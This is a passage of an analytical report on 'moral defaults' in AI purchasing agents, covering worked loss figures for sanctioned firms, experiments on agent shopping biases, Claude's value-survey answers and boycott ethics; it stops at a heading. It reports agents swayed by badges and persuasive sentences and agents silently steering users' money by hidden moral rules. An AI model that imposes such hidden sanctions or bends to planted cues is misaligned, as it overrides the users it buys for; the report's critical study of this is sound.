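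A correlation of 0.1 could arise if ten developers of equal size each chose one rule independently, since two agents picked at random would then share a developer about one time in ten. The chance that all ten developers' agents sanction Firm A is then about six in a million. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models correlation differently. With probability ρ all the agents do the same thing, and otherwise they act independently. Under that model the standard deviation is the same, but the chance that every agent sanctions Firm A is 3%. A firm worried about being refused by every agent therefore needs to know why agents agree as well as how much.

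Market concentration raises the correlation. If one developer makes half of all agent sales and five others make a tenth each, ρ is about 0.3 and the standard deviation is 25 points. Agents may also agree without a fixed rule. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model, though on reasoning problems rather than moral judgements about sellers.

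#### Why the spread matters

A loss that closes a business usually does more than twice the harm of a loss half as large, because the owner loses the business, the assistant loses a job, and couples lose deposits. The average loss is therefore not enough to measure the harm, as it would be if harm rose in proportion to lost sales.

One developer's agents handle 20% of Firm A's sales. If users decide separately and 30% choose the sanction, Firm A loses 6% of its sales and makes a profit of $2,600. If the developer decides for everyone through a default that nobody changes, Firm A has a 70% chance of losing no sales and making $5,000, and a 30% chance of losing 20% of its sales and making a $3,000 loss. Average profit is $2,600 in both cases, but the firm can make a loss only when the developer decides for everyone.

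Suppose harm rises with the square of lost sales, so doubling the loss quadruples the harm. Separate decisions then give a harm of 6² = 36. The single decision gives an average of 0.3 × 20² = 120, more than three times as much. The difference of 84 is the variance of the loss under the single decision.

Correlated decisions can also help a firm. If agents from all developers made 60% of Firm A's bookings and 30% of users independently chose the sanction, the firm would certainly lose 18% of its sales and probably close. If one decision with a 30% chance of a sanction covered the whole market, the firm would have a 70% chance of losing nothing. So the argument for spreading decisions across users holds only where the firm could survive the average loss.

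Even if the developer judges sellers better than its users do, that may not justify the bigger gamble. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers that rank the same candidates and then hire in random order. Each can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Under certain conditions, each employer does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if they both used their own evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the employer that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, when an independent evaluation of the remaining candidates might have led to a better hire.

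This applies only partly to purchasing. A photographer can take only one wedding a day, much as a candidate can take only one job, but a retailer can sell lamps to everyone. The model also measures the quality of hires and doesn't include moral disagreement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention, but don't model, a harm closer to Firm A's. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it ranks badly may be shut out of the whole market.

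### What happens next

The couples who would have hired Firm A still need a photographer, so most of its lost sales are spread among its competitors. Some of those competitors may also turn away same-sex couples without announcing it, in which case a rule that relies on published policies would reward them for keeping quiet. Once the competitors are booked for a Saturday in June, an agent with a ranking penalty will go back to Firm A, and r will fall.

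Firms may also change their policies before they lose anything. Gal and Elkin-Koren note that a supplier might change its terms in advance if it expects an algorithm to have market power. They are discussing prices and contract terms, and there appears to be no documented case of a firm dropping a contested policy because of purchasing agents. But even the possibility of the rule gives firms an incentive to do so. An 18% loss would cost Firm A $7,200 a year, so a 30% chance of the rule has an expected cost of $2,160 a year. A photographer who adopted the policy because his local customers liked it may drop it for that sum, but one who believes that dropping it would betray his faith probably won't.

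Firm B might give in sooner. Suppose it sells $10 million of goods a year with the same margins, and its grant programme costs $200,000. A rule that cut its sales by 18% would cost it $720,000 a year. The owner may believe in the programme and still end it. The loss formula would then give zero, because the agents would have no reason to sanction the firm, but the Black founders who had hoped to apply would lose their chance at a grant.

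A firm can also change what agents see without changing its conduct. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect suppliers to exploit the blind spots of shopping algorithms. Firm A could take the policy off its website and tell two women that it is already booked. That would be worse for the couple than an open refusal, because they might ask several photographers before realising why they were being turned down.

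#### A private rule that works like a regulation

When firms adjust in advance, a default works much like a regulation, because it sets a standard of conduct and penalizes firms that break it. It also affects people who never use the agent. If Firm A drops its policy, a couple who book by telephone benefit too.

Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people send Claude similar messages. It also warns that nudging users towards Claude's own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic was writing about conversations, but a rule for purchases also reaches many people, and it directly affects where their money goes.

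US consumer law is also beginning to encourage third parties that can help consumers, in addition to policing sellers (Van Loo 2026). This shift does not give a developer authority to decide which firms discriminate. A legislature that bans Firm A's policy has to pass a law that voters can see and a court can strike down, whereas a developer can steer its agents away from Firm A by adding one line to their instructions. Firm A may notice only that fewer couples are calling.

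Competition law gives a rough sense of scale. US antitrust agencies presumed that joint buying groups helped competition if they made less than 35% of purchases of a product, and Gal and Elkin-Koren saw no reason to exempt groups formed by algorithms. If the invented figures held for the whole market, one developer's agents would make 20% of purchases and all developers' agents together would make 40%. But the guideline was about bargaining power, not moral sanctions.

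#### When this would be a success

For someone who is sure that Firm A does wrong, the best outcome is that the photographer drops his policy, keeps all his bookings and serves every couple who asks. No firm closes, no user pays more, and the people he used to turn away are better off. Almost everyone today would consider a default against segregated shops a success if it had worked this way.

A developer that wants firms to change their policies should publish the rule, so that firms know what to change, and lift the sanction once the conduct stops. Gal and Elkin-Koren imagine an algorithm that avoids members of a price-fixing cartel until they lower their prices, and a moral default could work the same way. A secret filter can't reliably do this, because a firm that doesn't know why its sales have fallen may cut prices or close without ever considering a change of policy.

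The pressure works just as well when the developer's verdict is mistaken. The same calculation that leads one retailer to stop turning customers away leads another to end a grant programme, whether or not the programme was wrong. A firm's compliance is therefore weak evidence that the developer was right.

### What would make the loss smaller

If agents handle 0.2% of online spending, as Bain estimates, the loss in the worked example falls from 18% to 0.09%. With the other figures unchanged, Firm A would break even if agents made about 28% of its sales, or 14% if every developer adopted the rule. The top figure in Bain's broad forecast for 2030 is 25%, which is below the first threshold but above the second. A typical firm may therefore be able to survive a single developer's default for years, but an industry-wide default could become dangerous sooner.

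A higher opt-out rate also protects the firm. In the example, the loss falls to the break-even point when 37.5% of users change the default. If everyone who rejects the view opted out, the opt-out rate would be 70% and Firm A would lose 6%, all of it from users who think its policy is wrong. This would remove the 12 points of loss that come from users who reject the view. But users can opt out only if they know the rule exists, and they have little reason to look for a hidden filter.

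Rival agents could reduce c. Gal and Elkin-Koren argue that an algorithm that excludes good suppliers becomes less valuable to its users, and that competition should limit the practice. They make an exception when buyers want to avoid a firm, such as one that exploits child labour. Competition might therefore produce agents with different moral defaults on a contested question, and users could choose among them. That would lower the correlation across the market, and some agents would still book Firm A.

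Several things can keep users from switching to an agent with a different rule. A couple who don't know they paid $200 extra have no reason to switch. Gal and Elkin-Koren add that a user who switches may lose the personal history that made the old agent useful, and that large platforms can make their own assistant the one people start with. Rival developers may also adopt the same rule to avoid criticism. Their agents may influence each other too. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reports evidence that AI agents revise their choices when they are unsure and other agents seem confident.

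Finally, a sanction can divert a sale only if another seller can take it. If Firm A is the only photographer free on the day, a ranking penalty has no effect because no other firm can be ranked above it. A filter returns an empty list, and the couple must book Firm A themselves, change the date or go without photographs. A moral default therefore has the least effect on a firm with no competitors, although couples are harmed most when such a firm turns them away.

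## Do users keep defaults, and do AI agents judge alike?

The argument against moral defaults includes two claims about behaviour: that most users keep the developer's rule, and that different agents treat a given firm the same way. Several experiments have tested how agents shop, but none gave users a setting to change, so the claim about users rests on less direct evidence.

### How many users would change the setting

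In the worked example, Firm A breaks even once 37.5% of users change the default. The argument therefore needs a large majority of users to keep it, but not nearly all of them.

Many employees who would never have filled in a form to join a pension scheme stay in it once their employer enrols them. But results from pensions or electricity don't translate directly into an opt-out rate for a shopping agent, partly because experiments on defaults often measure how much the default changes people's choices, not how many people opt out. Suppose 85% of a supplier's customers choose a green electricity tariff when they have to ask for it, and 90% have it when the supplier signs everyone up. The opt-out rate is only 10%, yet the default changed the tariff of 5% of customers. Firm A's total loss depends on how many users keep the rule. To work out how much of that loss the default caused, we also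 need to know how many of those users would have chosen the rule anyway.

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. Journals are more likely to publish experiments in which a nudge worked, and researchers disagree about how much this inflates the average published effect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews typically put the average effect of nudges on people at around 6% to 9%. In the worked example, 6% of users would have set the sanction themselves. If a moral default did no better than the average nudge and added 9 percentage points, 15% of the developer's users would sanction Firm A. The firm would lose 3% of its sales, which it could survive.

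That is probably too low, because a default affects everyone who does nothing, including people who don't know it exists, while a "best seller" label affects only people who read it. The opt-out rate also depends partly on how the developer presents the rule. Hardly anyone will find a hidden filter, but many more users, especially those who think the photographer does nothing wrong, may opt out if the agent announces the rule before each booking and offers a button to switch it off.

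There is better evidence that shoppers say little when they ask for help. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) draws on 117 real requests for product advice from public collections of chatbot conversations. The median request was eight words long. The researchers had left out very specific requests, which tend to be longer, and the people in these collections are unusually interested in technology. Even so, few shoppers are likely to mention a seller's views on marriage in such a short request.

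ChatGPT asked the user a clarifying question in 82% of the answers in which it recommended a product, and Gemini did so in 94%. These questions aimed to narrow down the choice of product. A purchasing agent could also ask users for their views on sellers' conduct, and those who answered would no longer depend on the default.

### What agents buy when nobody tells them

In August 2025, Allouah and colleagues ran their mock shop with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released that year. The shop offered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and each results page showed eight listings taken from Amazon, in two rows of four. To see which products the agents favoured, the researchers repeated each purchase 1,000 times, changing only the products' positions on the page.

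Copies of the same model had the same leanings but did not all buy the same thing. Claude chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, in 45% of runs, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. At that rate, two Claude agents choosing independently would both pick it about 20% of the time. A fixed list of firms to avoid would produce far more agreement. But shuffling the page created some of the variation. Shoppers who send the same request to the same shop may see much the same page, so their agents could agree more than these did.

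Allouah and colleagues found that agents never picked the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers, although no rule told them to avoid either brand. A default that considers only price and quality can therefore also leave a firm with no agent sales, the same practical problem Firm A would have, even if nobody has judged the firm morally.

In a further experiment, the researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges. From the agents' choices they estimated how much each feature was worth, expressed as the price change that would cancel it out:

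| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

A seller with an "Overall Pick" badge, for example, could nearly double its price and still sell as often to Claude agents. All three models responded in the same direction to every change in the table, but by widely varying amounts. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, says each model creates a miniature market with its own pattern of demand.

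The badge results are the most relevant to Firm A because an accusation of discrimination could also reach an agent as a few words beside a listing. When the agents received the products as a structured list instead of a web page, the "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model. The "Sponsored" tag lowered it from 10% to between 1.8% and 8.9%. The experiment does not show whether an accusation would have a strong effect, like the "Overall Pick" badge, or a weak one, like the "Sponsored" tag on Gemini.

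A developer can also change what its agents buy without intending to. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The listings stayed the same, but the Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a different office lamp became the most frequently chosen. A firm that sells mainly through agents could suddenly lose much of its business after such an update. But model behaviour doesn't drift constantly. When the researchers repeated their tests in late September, Claude and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same results as in August.

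#### More models, and some people

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ABxLab, a tool that alters a shop's web pages before the agent sees them. Each agent compared two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. Over more than 80,000 trials, the researchers varied prices, ratings and short sentences under the product titles. They also asked 30 people to make 50 choices each from the same pairs.

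For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 34 to 81 percentage points. For people, the difference was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. When ratings and prices were equal, short persuasive sentences and offers moved the choices of most models by roughly 10 to 60 points. The most effective was the claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Two discouraging statements, that a newer version was available and that buyers couldn't return the product, also shifted choices.

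Making a difference between products larger often had little further effect. Even doubling the price made agents only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper product. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents used something close to yes-or-no rules. If agents treated an accusation of discrimination this way, a penalty that the developer meant to be small could in effect exclude accused sellers.

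A follow-up study suggests that agents do weigh such sentences against price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, including older ones such as GPT-4o. Each of the six kinds of added wording won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase that offset it ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price, depending on the wording.

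Agents can therefore look more alike than they are in a test that uses only equal prices. Suppose ten agents all avoid Firm A because of the accusation when every photographer charges the same. If the next-cheapest photographer charges 10% more than Firm A, the agents may split. One that would pay up to 2% more to avoid Firm A will still book it, while one that would pay up to 20% more will not.

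Evidence on the assistants in use in late 2026 concerns advice, not purchases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each of their 117 requests three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The recommended products often changed between repeats of the same request. For the same request, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their cited websites, and in 77% of comparisons they shared none. If one assistant finds a news report about Firm A's policy and another doesn't, the two assistants may treat the firm differently even if both follow the same moral rule.

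### When a user gives an instruction

A default matters less if agents follow users who override it. Cherep and colleagues tested this by adding a short description of the user to the agent's task. Expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect when the description said the user didn't trust experts' recommendations. When it said the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed the endorsement almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings.

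The second result could be a problem for users who hold moral views but don't treat them as absolute. A woman might tell her agent that she would rather not hire photographers who turn away gay couples, and mean only that she would pay $100 more to avoid one. An agent that treats her preference as an absolute rule could reject Firm A at any price and book someone who costs twice as much.

Allouah and colleagues found less effect when they told their agents not to be influenced by a product's position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the same positions about as strongly as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only partly. But when the researchers added that the user was price sensitive, all three models gave far more weight to price. Agents may follow instructions about a user's preferences more reliably than instructions to ignore a bias they already have.

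It is therefore hard to predict how the agent would respond if a user wrote, "I don't care about the owner's opinions, just find me a good photographer." It might drop any moral penalty, as it did with expert endorsements, or keep some of it, as it did with position. If it keeps some, fewer users have really opted out than the settings page shows.

### One model's moral opinions

A model can also lean towards one side of a moral question when nobody has written a rule about it. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, chose the 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most, put them to Claude Sonnet 4, and compared its answers with those of people in 90 countries. The constitution is the set of written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The questions covered subjects such as homosexuality, religion, gender roles and military rule.

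Claude was asked each question five times. It gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions that had more than one usable answer. Its overall pattern of answers was closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions, Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, it answered 10 out of 10, while the national averages ranged from 1.12 to 9.02.

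That comparison may make Claude look more unusual than it is. Any single person who answered 10 would also fall outside the range of national averages, because an average includes everyone else's answers. The consistency of Claude's answers matters more for purchasing. Answers to the question on homosexuality would vary widely among a million people even in the most tolerant country, but might hardly vary among a million copies of Claude.

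Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a parent asked how to respond to a son who had just come out as gay. Some requests began "I'm writing to you from", followed by one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. A second copy of Claude rated the position each answer implied, and a human rater who checked 40 of the ratings largely agreed with them.

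Naming a country barely changed the advice. The average shift (Cohen's d) was 0.11, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. No country produced a statistically significant change. In three quarters of the comparisons with national data, the advice didn't shift at all. When it did, it moved towards the named country's average 60% of the time.

A developer that wanted its agents to follow each country's moral views couldn't rely on the model to infer them from the user's location, and would have to write the differences into the rules. A country's name is weak evidence of a user's beliefs, though, and a user who described her own might get different advice.

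Claude's tone varied more than its positions. On gender and family, 80% of its answers took a clear side. On moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, only 13% did, while 76% presented several views and leaned towards one. An agent choosing between two photographers has to give one of them the whole booking unless it stops to ask the user, so a mild preference in conversation could become a lost sale for the other.

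#### From opinions to purchases

These answers don't show that Claude would sanction Firm A, because a view about homosexuality doesn't settle whether buyers should penalise a seller.

Claude's principles don't settle the matter either. The ones Pourdavood lists include choosing the least discriminatory response, which critics of Firm A would cite, and choosing the response most respectful of freedom of conscience and religion, which its defenders would cite. The survey questions Pourdavood describes are even less helpful on Firm B, since none of them concerns grants restricted by race.

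Evidence on other developers' models is older and less direct. Pourdavood cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which OpenAI's GPT models also gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In one study, telling the model to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries. GPT's answers may therefore have been easier to change than Claude's, but the GPT studies used different questions and stronger instructions.

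Two models whose answers resemble those of people in the same countries may still disagree about Firm A, because people in those countries disagree about such cases too. A better comparison would ask current models from several developers the same question about the same firm. If those models agreed about Firm A, they might share a sound judgement or a common bias, whereas models that all prefer a higher-rated lamp may be responding to the same good reason.

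### Three sources of sameness

Agents could end up sanctioning the same firm for any of three reasons:

- A written rule. The developer instructs every agent to avoid photographers who decline same-sex weddings.
- Shared weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its responses. Agents built on the same model have the same weights, so they may lean the same way without any rule.
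- Similar training across developers. Companies that train on much of the same text, with similar methods, may produce models with similar leanings, even though they never agreed on a policy.

Only the written rule can be changed by editing a policy. If the developer deletes the line about photographers, its agents will stop following that rule.

A leaning in the weights is harder to remove, and the developer may not know about it. Pourdavood's study gives some evidence of such leanings. Claude refused to answer 15% of the time when instructed to complete a survey, and 44% of the time without that instruction. But on the 33 questions it answered in both cases, its answers were almost identical (correlation 0.98). The instruction seems to have made Claude more willing to answer, but it doesn't seem to be the source of the opinions.

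So an agent may still consider more than price and quality after its developer deletes a moral default. It could pass over Firm A because of something it learned in training. The developer could add a rule telling the agent to ignore sellers' conduct, but such rules don't always work, as with the instruction to ignore position. The developer might have to retrain the model and then test its purchases again, since an upgrade can change them in unexpected ways.

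Five shopping apps from different companies may also share the same leanings if they run on one model, even if each app has its own rules. Different models from one developer may be similar too. When Pourdavood gave the same survey to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, its answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those of Claude Sonnet 4. A user who switches to another app, or to a cheaper model from the same company, may therefore get much the same moral outlook.

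Similar training would be the hardest of the three to change, because no single developer controls it. There is some sign of it in shopping, where models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all tended to favour higher-rated products, and many responded to the same persuasive sentences. But GPT-4.1 preferred products in the first column of a page, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash those in the third. Models may agree most where their training text gives a clear reason for a choice. It is uncertain whether that text leads them to a clear view of Firm A, since it contains arguments on both sides.

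Why the agents judge alike also affects what a sanctioned firm can do. If the cause is a written rule, Firm A can ask the developer to withdraw it, and journalists can ask to see it. If the shared judgment comes from the model's weights, the developer can truthfully say that it has no policy on photographers while its agents keep avoiding Firm A. The firm would then need purchase data to show that anything was wrong.

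### The missing test

We found no published experiment in which purchasing agents chose between sellers, one of whom was accused of discrimination. The closest work, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), reports five studies of how people respond to AI that checks whether others follow ethical rules, but these studies don't show what a purchasing agent would do.

Without a written rule, the correlation between agents' decisions about Firm A could be close to 0 or close to 1. The high correlations measured within a single model are weak evidence here, because they come from reasoning problems, which have a right answer to converge on.

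The method that Buecheler and colleagues used could fill much of this gap. A researcher would create listings for two photographers with the same ratings and similar portfolios, and add one sentence to the first: "The owner does not photograph same-sex weddings." The request would come from a man and a woman, so that both photographers could do the job. The researcher would then raise the second photographer's price until agents chose each photographer half the time. If that happened at a premium of 8%, the policy would reduce Firm A's chance of being chosen as much as an 8% difference in price would.

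The test would need a comparison with a harmless sentence of the same length, such as one about the owner's studio, because any extra sentence might affect the choice. Repeating the test with a sentence about Firm B's grant programme would show whether agents penalise both firms or only one. Running it with copies of one model, and then with models from several developers, would help to separate the effects of shared weights from those of similar training. Running it with and without a written rule would show how much difference the rule makes.

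The interface used for the test would also matter. Most of these experiments use the interface that companies provide for programmers, which can behave differently from the product shoppers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical requests to both versions of ChatGPT, a fraction of a second apart, and on average 12% of the websites cited appeared in both answers. An agent that ignores Firm A's policy in the laboratory might therefore act on it in a shopping app because the app had found the policy online.

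## Is a sanction set by default still the buyer's own boycott?

A couple who object to Firm A's policy can hire another photographer, and hardly anyone would ask them to justify it. Suppose instead that they have never heard of the policy, and their AI agent passes over Firm A because the developer wrote a rule against firms with such policies. Firm A loses the booking either way, but in the second case the couple never decided to withhold it, so the freedom to boycott may not cover them.

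### The freedom to shop by conscience

Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, trace the usual view of boycotts to freedom of contract, which includes the freedom not to make a contract. People turn down products every day because of price or brand, so a moral objection should be as good a reason as any. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, describe the same view in terms of rights. No company has a right to a customer's business, so a customer who leaves does not wrong it.

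Mills and Saprai think this leaves some cases out. A buyer who has signed a contract with a printer, and then learns that the printer mistreats its workers, is no longer free to walk away. They argue that conscience and personal integrity can still justify breaking the contract, within limits, even if the printer never changes its behaviour. If her permission depended on results, she would have to know how many other buyers would join her and how attached the printer was to its methods, and buyers rarely know either of these things.

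John Stuart Mill drew a related distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought we may avoid someone we have a low opinion of and warn our friends about him. That person may end up lonely, but only because many people have each chosen whom to spend time with. Mill objected to setting out to punish someone for faults that concern only himself.

Firm A can't claim Mill's full protection, because turning customers away affects the customers, and Mill allowed society to punish conduct that harms others. His distinction still helps, because couples who each decide to avoid Firm A resemble the people who stop inviting the man to dinner, while a developer that steers every couple away has arranged for Firm A to lose their business.

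### When a boycott becomes vigilantism

The philosopher Waheed Hussain went further in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). He had no quarrel with people who avoid a product to keep their own hands clean. He was concerned with buyers who try to make firms change by rewarding or punishing them. These buyers use market power to settle a public question, he argued, so they should act as though they were taking part in making a law. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his six conditions for such pressure, which in short are:

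1. It takes away nobody's basic liberties.
2. It aims to advance a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
4. The process that guides the pressure is representative and deliberative.
5. That process produces standards and arguments that could support future laws.
6. The campaign aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, to put the issue before legislators.

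Hussain worried partly about inequality, since rich and well-organised buyers have more say in a market than in an election. He also wanted to keep political quarrels out of everyday dealings, so that people who disagree can still trade with one another. He waived his conditions in cases of grave injustice, such as apartheid.

The six conditions don't apply to buyers who look only at price and quality. Hussain exempts them because markets can make some people better off without making anyone worse off, but only if buyers' purchases reveal what they want. Moral defaults would interfere with this. If the couple's agent books the $2,200 photographer because of a hidden rule, other photographers may conclude that the couple preferred his pictures, even though the couple expressed neither a taste nor an objection.

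#### Three replies

Fink and Schubert call Hussain's position incoherent. On his view, a buyer whose boycott violates a supplier's freedom of expression could put herself in the right by becoming selfish and caring only about bargains. A buyer's motive is also a poor predictor of her effect. One person's principled boycott of a multinational changes nothing, while price-led buying, as Hussain admitted, has helped to create new kinds of work and even new cities. His premises therefore imply that the democratic requirements both do and do not apply to price-led buying. Fink and Schubert conclude that his reasoning supports a test based on the actual effects of purchases, perhaps limited to those the buyer could foresee.

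Such a test would excuse nearly every individual shopper, but not a developer whose agents handle a fifth of a firm's sales, even if the developer chose a price-and-quality default.

In *Ethical Consumerism* (2018), Kate MacDonald and Christian Barry defend what they call "market vigilantism". Matsuo's study of whether ethical buying threatens liberal democracy, *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* (2023), summarises their case. They argue that Hussain assumes formal politics works far better than it does. Companies already influence laws through lobbying, donations and advertising, and a boycott may be the best answer ordinary people have. They add that asking a firm to do more than the legal minimum doesn't overturn any law, and that there is usually no clear moment at which a legislature has "addressed" an issue. But they expect boycotters to question their own information, look for more when it is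 easy to find, and hold back if their grounds are poor.

Matsuo also cites Brian Berkey's point that some good changes shouldn't be required by law. People can campaign against sexist advertisements and still oppose a ban, because it would restrict speech. Critics of Firm A could use this argument. If the Constitution protects a photographer's refusal, customers may be the only people who can lawfully put pressure on him.

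But this defence is meant for consumers who join forces against powerful companies. With a moral default, a powerful company signs consumers up for the boycott, and many of them don't know it. The defence fits much better when a group of users switch on the same setting themselves.

The third reply is from Hassoun's *Consumption and Social Change*. She argues that people may buy what they like under just institutions if they follow the rules, but face more moral limits under unjust ones. Even then, they may pursue change that is actually good, whether or not they do so democratically. She rejects the view that buyers may promote whatever they believe to be good. Her example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives logging companies a share in its decisions. If critics are right that this weakens its protection of forests, buyers may support a less inclusive scheme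 that protects forests better.

Albertsen (2022), in *Democratic ethical consumption and social justice*, answers that buyers seldom know in advance which route will produce the better result. He drops Hussain's conditions about existing laws, future laws and the legislative agenda, at least as Hussain worded them. He keeps the condition about representative deliberation, partly because discussion among different people can improve decisions when nobody is sure of the outcome. He thinks logging companies that speak for their own profits don't make a process representative.

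Hassoun's test is hardest to apply to a contested question. Critics and defenders of Firm A each think their side would bring about the genuinely good change. One side may be right, but a developer can't use the test until it knows which. In the meantime, the developer can follow Albertsen's preference for deliberation.

### The argument from the buyer's judgement

None of these philosophers was writing about software that buys things for people. The following argument is this report's own extension of their debate:

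1. The permission to boycott rests on the buyer's own judgement.
2. A user who keeps a default has often made no judgement about the seller.
3. The sanction then needs a justification from the developer, who wrote the rule.
4. On a contested discrimination question, the developer lacks the standing to give one.
5. So a moral default on such a question sanctions sellers without adequate justification, at least when it acts for users who made no judgement.

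#### Does a boycott need a judgement?

Taken literally, the opening premise is false. If buyers may turn a seller down for any reason, they may also do so for no reason. A couple who toss a coin to choose between photographers do not wrong the one who loses.

The argument needs only the weaker premise that the freedom to withhold a purchase belongs to the buyer, and that other people need her authority to use it for her. Suppose a woman sends a personal shopper to find a good camera for $800. The shopper once quarrelled with the owner of the cheapest store, and so skips it. The woman could have skipped that store over a quarrel of her own, but she didn't ask the shopper to pursue one.

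This version of the argument supports users' complaints better than sellers'. The camera store had no right to the sale, so the woman who paid too much has the clearest complaint. Firm A has a complaint of its own only if we also accept something like Hussain's claim that organised market pressure must meet democratic standards. Someone who rejects that claim can still object, on the users' behalf, to a moral default.

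#### Does keeping a default express a judgement?

A sanction set by default can still be the buyer's own boycott, but a user who was never shown the choice hasn't made a decision. She does make one if her agent asks, "I skip photographers who turn away same-sex couples. Keep this on?" and she presses yes.

Many users will fall somewhere in between. For example, a woman may never have seen the setting but would condemn Firm A's policy if she heard about it. She has less to complain about than a user who thinks the policy is fine. But condemning a firm is different from deciding to pay more to avoid it. The University of Guelph's *Why people say they care about ethical shopping often buy differently* explains that people express stronger ethical intentions in surveys than they act on in shops, where price often matters more. She might dislike the policy and still book Firm A to save $200, so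 a developer couldn't infer her choice from her opinion alone.

One possible defense of the default is that it keeps the buyer from becoming complicit in a wrong, whether or not she chose the boycott. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* examines the view that a buyer is complicit when she knowingly joins in a company's wrongdoing, and questions whether a purchase counts as joining in. Even if it does, a buyer who has never heard of the policy isn't knowingly joining in. To help her avoid complicity, an agent could tell her about the policy before she pays and let her decide.

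#### Does the burden fall on the developer?

The people who organise a human boycott carry more responsibility than those who follow it. Kingston (2019) argues in *Bad Goods* that organisers should make their campaigns more deliberative and democratic, because mass political buying threatens several liberal-democratic values. He was writing about global supply chains, but a developer that sets a moral default resembles the organisers he describes.

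Unlike boycott organisers, a developer can also set a sanction for many buyers without persuading them. Mills and Saprai point out that a boycott is not a blockade, because boycotters can withhold their own trade and try to persuade others but can't control what other buyers do. Since organisers have to persuade people to join, each person has a chance to refuse. A developer should therefore have to offer at least as good a justification as an organiser would.

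Users who switched on the sanction themselves, or read about it and kept it, can answer for their own share of Firm A's losses, so the burden doesn't fall on the developer for their purchases. In the worked example, only 6% of users would have set the sanction unprompted.

#### Does the developer lack standing?

"Standing" here means the authority to impose a penalty on other people's behalf. A defender of moral defaults has most reason to attack this premise.

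One possible source of a developer's authority is knowledge. In 2018 some Seattle shoppers stopped buying Chinook salmon to leave more for endangered orcas. According to Lechterman and colleagues, regulators already kept the fishery sustainable, so the boycott hurt fishers without helping the orcas. A developer could have checked this once for millions of users. It could also read thousands of company policies and meet MacDonald and Barry's standard of care more easily than any shopper. But on a contested question, a developer could know the facts and still not know who is right.

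Authority could also come from the people a company represents. Lechterman and colleagues ask in whose name a company speaks when it joins a boycott, since executives can take political positions without consulting shareholders or staff. They were discussing companies that withdrew their own advertising, whereas a developer withdraws its users' money and hasn't consulted those users either. They also warn that a company may back a boycott because it hurts a competitor. A developer that sells advertising or runs a marketplace could have a similar motive, which users would find hard to detect.

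Hassoun has a related objection to some ethical-buying campaigns. Binghamton University reports that she opposes letting a group of companies choose its own measures, because this can lead to greenwashing.

A developer might still earn some authority. Matsuo proposes seven standards for "restrained vigilantism", including transparency, proportionate harm, care for bystanders, and openness about whose interests a campaign represents. Beck (2018) also says boycott campaigns should be proportionate and transparent. A developer could publish its rule and the reasons for it, cap the penalty, consult both photographers and same-sex couples, and review the rule every year.

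That would be far better than a hidden filter, but the developer would still have to say whose view the rule reflects. If the developer follows the majority of its users, it spends the minority's money on a cause they reject. If it follows its own staff, it has given users no reason to go along. The premise therefore holds for a developer that writes the rule alone, but is more doubtful for one that builds a fair process around it.

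### Four objections

#### Users consent by choosing the agent

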